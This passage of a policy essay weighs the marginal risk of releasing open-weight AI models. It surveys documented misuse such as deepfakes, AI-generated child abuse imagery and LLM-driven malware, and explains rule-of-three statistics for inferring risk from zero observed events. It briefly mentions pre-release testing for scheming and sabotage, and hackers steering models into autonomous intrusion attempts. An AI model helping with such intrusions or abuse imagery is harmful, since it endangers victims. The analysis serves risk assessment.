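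3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these used open models. Closed models were not an obvious improvement, because a provider cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
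5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

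They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Step four is an argument from the absence of observed misuse. The other steps make it more persuasive by giving reasons to expect little extra harm, even if some of it went unseen.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues used the same procedure and judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned open model let non-experts make them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone or laptop. There were already victims, and good defences seemed hard to build.

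Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps, each covering a different kind of misuse, including disinformation, targeted phishing and biological weapons. Six were incomplete. For several kinds of misuse, the evidence of marginal risk was weak, which does not mean that the risk was low. They said that the incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, only insufficient to show a marginal risk. They also acknowledged that their procedure does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

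### What has changed since 2024

The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* by the AI company Thinking Machines. The model also wrote working attacks without human guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

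Both models are closed, and AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The assumption in step six that defenders have better tools may therefore still hold, but only for defenders with that access, and only during the lag. An open release can add risk by ending the lag, even if a closed model can already do the same things.

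Good comparisons have remained scarce since the 2024 conclusions. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models.

### US policy since the 2024 recommendation

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the marginal-risk approach in a report that President Biden ordered in 2023. Under the definition in the report's *Background* chapter, a risk is marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from models that are already public.

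NTIA found these conditions hard to assess with the evidence it had. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the model was released. It also said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

NTIA's *FACT SHEET*, published on July 30, 2024, recommended that the government monitor for risks but not restrict the weights of the models then available. According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, officials should collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act on it quickly, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence in both directions, but it depended on the government building the capacity to monitor.

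Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. They found no enforceable US rules specifically for open-weight models that July. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

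The resulting framework is voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies that day that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. By August 13, the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

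The original exemption was odd from a marginal-risk point of view, because it would have given the government an early look at closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, but not at open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

Congress is considering different approaches to AI models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

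### The Inkling assessment

Developers already use the comparison to decide what to publish. In 2026 Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it said were not the most capable available. It mainly considered whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" to the risk from existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines describes three sets of tests. It tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of hacking, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tried direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts paired with innocent look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

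Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking, Scale AI at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research at behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. They found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that already posed by open-weight models. The company also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and these were still comparable to existing models.

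Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", because a model can also add risk by making an existing ability easier to use. It therefore considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would add risk in this way.

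If the tests were good, this is a strong argument for release, because anyone refused Inkling could have downloaded something at least as useful for the same purpose. But the company was judging its own product, and it reports the comparisons in words, without scores, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference had to be for the tests to detect it. The conclusion also covers only what Inkling adds to the existing open-weight models, and if those models are dangerous, a model that matches them is dangerous too.

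### Small steps that add up

Comparing each model with the latest ones can also let the total risk drift upwards. Suppose each release raises the risk by 10% over the one before, and everyone treats an increase below 25% as immaterial. Every release passes, but after ten of them the risk is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. Compared with the starting point instead, the third release would fail because its risk is 1.33 times the original.

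The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two possible baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

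The choice of comparison can change the answer. OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss-120b covered practical know-how and troubleshooting in biological work. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss added very little. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so gpt-oss might add much more when compared with a novice using a search engine.

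Drift occurs only if some developer goes beyond existing models rather than matching them. That developer may have looser standards. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Or the tests may be too coarse to detect a 10% increase, so that several developers exceed existing models without knowing it. Standards can also fall suddenly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that one company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to do the same at once.

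The comparison is also less reliable when several developers act at about the same time. Suppose three companies are each about to publish an equally dangerous model. Each can correctly say that its own release adds almost nothing if the other two go ahead, yet together they add the whole risk. Marginal risk is a sound concept for a single decision when the other models are already available, but it is much weaker when they are only expected. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in dismissing the concept as "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems".

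Defenders of open weights reply that defences improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models give more help to attackers. In the example, defences that cut the risk by 9% between releases would cancel each 10% rise almost exactly, but if they cut it by only 5%, the risk would still grow by about 55% over ten releases.

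Supporters also say open models help produce those defences. The July 2026 open letter, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), adds that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside Delangue in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Who is right probably depends on the type of attack, and people could measure how fast defences improve.

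Even if defences lag, a rule that compared every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what was available in 2023, might block a model that merely duplicates what anyone can already download, which would protect nobody. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs the recent baseline, while a government deciding how much total risk to accept needs the fixed one. Tse and colleagues in effect recommend using both, by comparing each release with existing tools and closed models and periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

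### Why an added risk is hard to see

Suppose authorities record 100 incidents of some crime in the year before a model's release, and the release raises the true rate to 120 a year. If nobody can trace the incidents to the model, only the total can show the rise.

Yearly counts vary by chance. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of each count equals its expected value. The difference between the two years then has a variance of 100 + 120 = 220 and a standard deviation of about 14.8, so the expected rise of 20 is about 1.35 standard deviations. Statisticians usually look for a difference of about two standard deviations before they rule out chance, and the observed rise would be that large only about 27% of the time. About 9% of the time, the second year would show no increase.

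If the crime had not existed before, 20 incidents would be almost impossible to miss. With an expected count of 20 and perfect detection, the chance of seeing none is about two in a billion. Those 20 incidents would be harder to notice among 100 that would have happened anyway, even though the added harm is the same.

An unchanged total is still weak evidence that the release added nothing. If the authorities counted 100 incidents in both years, the likelihood ratio for "the rate rose by 20%" against "the rate stayed the same" would be about 0.4. Someone who initially gave a rise a 50% probability should lower it to about 30%.

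The authorities would need more than four years of records both before and after the release to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If key models kept coming out at the pace of Lambert's list, about 20 more would appear in the later period, so nobody could say which one was responsible. The calculation also assumes that the rate would have stayed steady without the model. If incidents were already growing by 10% a year, half of the rise to 120 would have happened anyway. Real crime figures also usually vary more than the calculation assumes, because one gang can commit many crimes and police can change how they count them.

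## What misuse of open-weight models has been observed

Some kinds of misuse of open-weight models have been observed, but supporters and critics of open weights tend to assume there has been none and argue mostly about what that means. Since 2022, people have used open-weight image models to make sexual images of real women and children, on a large scale and partly on public websites. Hackers have also used open-weight language models, though it is often unclear whether the open weights made any difference.

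### Downloaded weights and hosted models

Whether a case of misuse counts against releasing weights openly depends on whose computers ran the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on private hardware leaves no records with any company. But many people use open-weight models without downloading them. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights and also runs its models on its own servers, where customers send requests as they would to a closed model. If a hacker uses that service, DeepSeek can log the requests, refuse them or close the account. The attack would have gone the same way if DeepSeek had kept its weights private, so the case is evidence about DeepSeek's safeguards but little evidence about open release.

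Other companies also host open-weight models. They can do this only because the weights are public, so misuse through their services has some connection to openness, but the host can still keep records and cut off users. Press reports often omit these differences.

### Sexual deepfakes of adults

On August 22, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into an image. It resembled OpenAI's DALL-E, except that anyone could download it (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

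The misuse seems to have begun before the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that users of the anonymous forum 4chan used a leaked copy to make pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities. The entry gives the date as August 17, five days before the official release, but it relies on a single TechCrunch article, so the exact date is uncertain.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, provide much stronger evidence. They searched Civitai, a site where people share modified image models, for variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Most were small add-on files that adjust a base model such as Stable Diffusion so that it reproduces one person's likeness. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted individual women. Not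 all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Not every variant is a case of misuse. Some people may have wanted a harmless picture of an actor, and only 14.5% of the variants carried the tag "sexy". But Civitai forbids sexual images of real people, so makers have a reason to hide a variant's sexual purpose, and some descriptions still hinted at one. Each variant can also produce any number of images, and Hawkins and colleagues counted only those that people had shared publicly and did not generate any images themselves.

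This misuse is unusually firmly linked to openness, because making such an add-on requires access to the base model's weights and the finished file is useless without them. Deepfakes are also a substantial part of what people do with these models. In a closer study of more than 15,000 variants of two model families, Hawkins and colleagues found that deepfake variants accounted for 8.5% of Civitai downloads for Stable Diffusion and 21% for Flux, a newer model from Black Forest Labs. Misuse of open image models has therefore been observed, as supporters of open weights say easy misuse would have been by now, after billions of downloads.

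Flux is also a useful test of the marginal-risk view, because people had already been making deepfakes with Stable Diffusion for two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. The number of new celebrity variants on Civitai jumped that month, and in December people uploaded almost 2,400 of them. In the closer study, 29% of the Flux variants were deepfakes, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion ones. Hawkins and colleagues point to Flux's better images and cheaper customisation. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the rise, since methods of customising models were improving anyway. Still, it suggests that a new model can add a good deal of harm by doing what an older one already did, but better and more easily.

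### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to have them removed. According to its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), its analysts first saw AI-generated images of this kind in spring 2023. A guide to making such images with one particular model dated from the beginning of that year, so offenders had started before the analysts noticed.

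In September 2023 the charity examined everything posted to one forum on the dark web (sites that people can reach only with software that hides their identity) and found 20,254 AI-generated images from that month. Twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours on the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal, and judged 2,978 of them criminal under UK law. Of those, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

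The evidence linking these images to a particular model comes from what offenders said to each other, since nobody traced the individual images. DailyAI's *Deep fake images of child sex abuse are rising, says new report* quotes Dan Sexton, the charity's chief technology officer, as saying that Stable Diffusion was the main tool people discussed on the forum. Such discussions are weaker evidence than a log file, but offenders had little reason to mislead one another about the tools they used.

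The Internet Watch Foundation's later report, *Harm without limits* (2026), gives the best evidence that openness itself matters to these offenders. It calls open-source systems their "tool of choice". Members of some dark-web forums warn each other against models that run on a company's servers, because the company might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban users who try such models. Critics of open weights object that no company can monitor how the models are used, and these offenders have considered closed models and rejected them for that reason. In most other kinds of misuse, one can only guess whether the person would have switched to a closed model.

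In 2025 the charity found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that realistically showed child sexual abuse. How fast the problem is growing depends on what one counts:

- The total was 14% higher than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).
- The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).
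- The number of videos went from 13 to 3,443.

If the total includes the videos, as it seems to, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video. The fall may also reflect where the analysts were looking, since the charity said in 2023 that it had limited staff and mostly searched places known for photographs of real abuse. The figures are therefore good evidence that the harm exists, but they don't reliably measure its size. They are also minimum figures, because the charity cannot see what people keep on their own devices or send through encrypted networks.

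AI-generated material remains a small share of the abuse imagery the charity handles, but the charity placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 modified models on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of real children whose abuse offenders had photographed years before. Models of one survivor, now in her twenties, are free for anyone to download.

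Children who report fake sexual images of themselves are unlikely to know whether an open-weight model was used. A British service called Report Remove lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of images that the children believed were fakes, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Some of the fakes may have come from open-weight models, some from commercial apps and some from ordinary photo editing.

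### Cyberattacks

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team found new malware in phishing emails to government officials. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes it as the first known malware to make a language model part of the attack itself. Once on a victim's computer, the malware prompted a model to write commands for exploring the machine and stealing data. The Ukrainian team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

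The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. Alibaba had published its weights in November 2024. The malware sent its requests to a copy hosted through Hugging Face, not to one the attackers ran themselves, and used about 270 access tokens, by one security firm's estimate in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face could therefore cut off the malware's access to the model, which nobody could have done if the attackers had set up their own server. The model may also have helped the attackers little, since an experienced group could probably have written such commands in advance.

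In a 2026 case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai had connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and could send it instructions through a messaging app. In one session in May, the model looked for targets on its own, chose a known software flaw, downloaded published attack code and tried to use it. When that failed, it searched for a more promising flaw and tried again. Unit 42 estimates that the model took minutes to do targeting work that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand.

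None of the model's attempts succeeded. The hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but used conventional methods rather than the model. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, therefore describes the campaign's impact as limited.

The hacker also used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so the case has almost no bearing on open weights. The logs show that DeepSeek developed the model, but not which version it was. The hacker had apparently tried OpenAI's models as well. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. DeepSeek had the same opportunity to block the hacker, but no company would have had it if the hacker had been running downloaded weights.

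Unit 42 learned of all this only through a blunder. The agent, responding to one of the hacker's messages, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the whole operation to the internet, including its logs. (A more careful hacker would not have appeared in the record at all.)

A month later, in August 2026, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* described more serious attackers. The article is a Bloomberg story that relies mainly on TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. TeamT5 says that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The firm obtained scripts and logs showing hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of their operations. One group used it to write attack code, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. A third attacked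 a Taiwanese company's email with a Chinese model identified only as "likely" DeepSeek.

If attacks really doubled, this is the kind of rise in total attacks that supporters of open weights say would be visible. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one firm did the counting, the groups may have had other reasons to attack more, and TeamT5 could not always tell which model they used. It is also unclear whether the groups downloaded the weights or used the hosted service. TeamT5's researchers say hackers like DeepSeek because they can customise it and run it cheaply, which would fit private use. But the researchers also cite its weak safeguards against hacking, which would matter less to someone who could remove them from a downloaded copy.

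The same researchers had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3, the much more capable model from July. They thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. A month is too short to conclude anything about K3, and if they are right, the lack of incidents so far is due more to the price of computing power than to the model being harmless.

Hackers use closed models too. TeamT5 found that a group had posed as an engineer doing authorised security tests and then used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against 30 organisations. So even if an attacker were proven to have used downloaded weights, we would not know whether they could have managed with a closed model.

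Unit 42 published another report on November 12, 2026, on attackers who used an open-source framework called Cairn to break autonomously into semiconductor, defence and civil-society organisations. These attacks succeeded, so they are more serious than the failed attempts in May. But a framework is the software that directs a model, so the model's weights may not have been public even though Cairn is open-source.

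### Fraud and terrorism

One would expect fraud to be the most common misuse of language models, because they are best at writing plausible messages and even an old model that runs on a laptop may be good enough. According to Clark, fraud was one of the worries about GPT-2 that eventually came true. But a fraudulent email carries no mark of the model that wrote it, and the victim usually knows only that money is missing. Nobody can say how much fraud involves open-weight models, and there is no first case from which to measure a lag, so it would be wrong to describe the record for fraud as quiet.

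AI systems have also played a part in a few dozen known terrorist plots and attacks. Here too the totals do not separate downloaded models from commercial chatbots, and in any one case the person may have learned only what a search engine would have provided. Tests show that open-weight models modified to stop refusing requests will help with almost anything a terrorist might ask. This is a reason for concern, but it does not show that terrorists have asked these models for help.

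### Biological attacks

A search on December 5, 2026, found no publicly documented biological attack in which the attacker used an open-weight model. This kind of misuse matters most to critics such as Amodei.

The statement covers completed attacks that became public. It does not cover people who asked a downloaded model for help and then gave up (there probably are some, given the attempts with closed models) or were stopped by police who didn't announce it. Such attacks were already very rare, so how much a few years without one shows depends on the forecast they are compared with.

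### From release to first documented misuse

The table lists the earliest documented misuse for each kind of harm that has a datable case, along with two later DeepSeek cases for comparison.

| Harm | Model and release | First documented misuse | Lag | Who found it | How firmly the model is identified | How the misusers ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of celebrities | Stable Diffusion, August 22, 2022 | August 17, 2022 | Minus 5 days | Journalists | Named in one press report | Leaked weights |
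| Images of child sexual abuse | Stable Diffusion, August 22, 2022 | Spring 2023 | 6 to 9 months | Internet Watch Foundation | From offenders' discussions | Downloaded weights |
| Deepfake variants of a newer model | Flux, August 2024 | August 2024 | Under a month | Hawkins and colleagues | Firmly, since the variants need Flux | Downloaded weights |
| Malware against Ukrainian officials | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | July 10, 2025 | 8 months | Ukraine's emergency response team | Exact model known | Copy hosted through Hugging Face |
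| Attempted break-ins by a hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek, version unknown | May 2026 | Unknown | Unit 42 | Developer known from logs | DeepSeek's hosted service |
| Hacking by groups linked to the Chinese state | DeepSeek, versions unknown | Reported August 2026 | Unknown | TeamT5 | Firmly in some cases, "likely" in others | Unclear |

The lags are measured to the first documented misuse, so the first actual misuse may have happened earlier. It certainly did for child abuse images, given the guide from early 2023. The table also includes only misuse that has already been discovered, so it omits whatever takes longest to discover.

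Even so, the differences make sense, because we should expect to wait longer for a first case when more has to happen between the model's output and the harm. With sexual images, the output is itself the harm. One person with a home computer can make them in an evening, many people want to, and they often share the results where others can see them. A hacker also needs a vulnerable target, and has good reason to hide. Someone planning a biological attack would need materials, a laboratory and months of work after getting the model's answer.

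A period without observed misuse therefore means different things for different harms. Observers have repeatedly found abuse of image models within a year of release. If a popular new image model went two years without anyone finding sexual deepfakes made with it, that would be surprising, and good evidence that its developer had helped prevent them. There is no known case of a biological attack carried out with a model's help, so we can't say how quickly investigators would find one or whether they would identify the model.

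### What "no misuse" has to specify

Anyone who says that an open-weight model has caused no harm needs to specify the kind of harm, how severe it would have to be, and what evidence would count. Brooks did part of this by limiting his claim to catastrophic risk. Thousands of abusive images are consistent with that claim, but they contradict the broader conclusion people can easily draw from it, that open-weight releases have turned out to be harmless.

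The July 2026 open letter has a similar problem. It calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms, but such harms have been evident for image models since at least 2023, so by the letter's own standard there is already a case for some protections. That standard does not determine which protections to adopt. Stopping the next release would not remove the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already have, but websites can refuse to host the add-ons. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai has blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse images, and they found no variants on the site that produced photorealistic images of children.

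But critics cannot simply apply this record to language models. Many people make sexual deepfakes, which shows that some users will misuse a model when doing so is easy and they face little risk. This is almost no evidence of whether a language model can help someone grow a pathogen, or whether anyone with such a model wants to grow one.

Severity matters within a single kind of harm too. The hacker in Zhuhai used a model to attempt break-ins, which is misuse by any ordinary definition, but none of the model's attempts did any damage. One person could say this case ends the period without observed misuse and another could leave it out, without either misstating the facts. People may therefore choose the threshold after they have seen the cases. A supporter of open release who first said that nobody would use these models for hacking can later say that no such attack has succeeded, and then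 that none has killed anyone. A critic can treat every failed attempt as a sign of disaster to come. Writing the threshold down before the release is the only protection against this.

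## How low a rate zero events can rule out

Suppose supporters and critics of open weights agree in advance on what counts as serious misuse, and then a year passes without a case. The true rate could be zero, one case every ten years, or even two a year, which would still leave a 14% chance of a year with none. Medical statisticians have a quick way to calculate how high the rate could be before a year without a case becomes implausible.

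### The rule of three

In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) imagined a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up better on medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on the new one covered 167 patients, and none had a reaction.

Call the chance that any one patient reacts $p$. If patients react independently of one another, the chance that none of $n$ patients reacts is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. To find the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the report, set this chance to 5%:

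$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. So $np$ is about 3, and

$p \approx 3/n$

This is the rule of three. For 167 patients it gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. The report therefore does not show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one. Showing that would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

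The Poisson formula gives the same result and suits events that happen over time. The chance of seeing no events, $e^{-m}$, is about 5% when the expected number $m$ is 3, so the upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by the exposure. One year without misuse rules out rates above about three events a year. Six months rule out only rates above about six a year, and ruling out rates above one event per decade takes about 30 years.

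Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn fellow surgeons. Keyhole surgery was growing rapidly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues collected well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder. None described a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series (about 750 operations, by the rule) to 12 in 100 for the smallest (about 25). Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to declare the keyhole operation "the method of choice" based on a single series.

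The paper recommends the shortcut for groups of more than 30 patients, but it is close to the exact answer even for smaller groups. For 20 patients, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

Any rate above the 95% upper bound would have produced an empty record less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, and the bound is not a best guess at the rate. For example, a year without a human-caused epidemic gives an upper bound of three such epidemics a year, but nobody thinks the real rate is anywhere near that high.

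In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5$n$) as a best guess of the risk, to be used alongside the worst-case estimate. In one of their examples, a national audit finds that 1 in 100 sepsis cases ends in an avoidable death. A hospital changes its treatment and then sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, which they interpret as an improvement on the national 1%. But a hospital whose risk was still 1% would see no avoidable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time. So although 0.8% is a more sensible estimate than 6%, the 50 patients are not good evidence that the new treatment works.

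### When the rule fails

The rule of three assumes that the rate is constant, that events are independent and that observers notice every one. Missed events raise the bound. If observers would notice only one misuse event in twenty, the bound is twenty times higher, so a year without observed misuse rules out only rates above 60 a year, rather than above three. If the rate is rising, the bound applies to the past year and may be too low for the next one.

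The rule also depends on the observations being independent. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* explains the rule with a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and concludes that fewer than 15% of pages have one. A reader of the post objected that typos may cluster, or that the early pages may have had more editing than the later ones. In either case, 20 pages without typos are weaker evidence about the rest of the book than the formula implies.

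Misuse probably also clusters, because one gang can carry out many attacks and others can copy its method. If attacks come in campaigns of five, a year without any rules out an average of more than about three campaigns a year. That still allows an average of about 15 attacks a year, in bursts with long gaps between them.

### Years, downloads, users or attempts

In the medical examples, each patient is one opportunity for something to go wrong, so it is obvious what to count. With an open-weight model, one could count years, downloads, malicious users or attempts. Another of Cook's readers pointed out that the rule gives the same upper limit of 1.5% whether a proofreader has checked 200 pages or 200 sentences without finding a typo. Cook replied that these are different probabilities, one per page and the other per sentence.

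The table shows how this affects a forecast, using invented figures for a hypothetical model that has just had a year without serious misuse.

| What one counts | Amount in the quiet year | Upper bound on the rate | Amount next year | Highest expected number of events next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 | 3 per year | 1 | 3 |
| Downloads | 100 million | 3 per 100 million | 300 million | 9 |
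| Malicious users | 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Serious attempts | 30 | 1 in 10 | 300 | 30 |

For the year just ended, each of the four bounds allows an expected three events. The bounds differ for the next year because the kinds of exposure grow at different speeds. The best unit of exposure is the one for which the chance of harm per unit is most likely to stay the same. By that test, downloads are a poor unit. Serious attempts are the closest equivalent to patients in a drug trial, but nobody can count them.

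A large denominator can also make a weak record look strong. By August 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about two billion times that year, with no known biological attack that involved one. By the rule of three, that limits such attacks to about 1.5 per billion downloads. If downloads continue at the same pace, that rate still allows three attacks over the next period of the same length. The rule gives the same limit from the length of the period alone, without the number of downloads.

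Pooling models has a similar effect. If the 18 key releases on Lambert's list came out at regular intervals, they had been publicly available for a combined total of about 37 years by December 2026. With no biological attack in that time, the upper bound is about 0.08 attacks per model per year. But all 18 models are still available, so this bound allows up to about 1.4 attacks a year in total. The calculation also assumes that the first Llama is as dangerous as the newest model on the list.

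This leaves calendar time, which anyone can measure. If open-weight models have been good enough at biology to matter for only 6 to 12 months, as their lag behind closed models suggests, seeing no attacks rules out rates above three to six attacks a year. Amodei and other critics worry about rates far below that, so this bound does not contradict them.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

Even a short period without observed attacks can be strong evidence against some forecasts. Suppose someone predicted that a model would lead to ten serious and visible attacks a year. That forecast implies five attacks in six months on average, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. If the forecast were one attack a year, the chance of seeing none in six months would be 61%. Six months without an observed attack therefore shifts the odds by about 90 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. Anyone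 defending the higher forecast would have to explain why so many attacks stayed hidden.

The same arithmetic rules out very little when events are rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's closed model o3 had already done it by April 2025.

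A year without an epidemic is weak evidence about which of the two rates is right. Such a year has a probability of 98.5% at the higher rate and 99.7% at the lower one, a likelihood ratio of 0.988. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% chance of being right should lower that to 49.7%. Shifting the odds by a factor of 20, about as much as a result at the 95% level, would take almost 250 years without such an epidemic.

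In general, the number of years without an event needed to shift the odds by a factor of 20 is about 3 divided by the difference between the two rates. If the lower rate is zero, this is the rule of three. The table applies the formula to the two forecasts of attacks above, to the experts' estimates and to three other pairs of rates.

| Lower rate, per year | Higher rate, per year | One quiet year multiplies the odds of the higher rate by | Quiet time needed for a factor of 20 |
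|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 10 events | 0.0001 | 4 months |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.988 | 250 years |
| 0.4% | 1.25% | 0.991 | 350 years |
| 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.991 | 350 years |
| 0.005% | 1% | 0.990 | 300 years |

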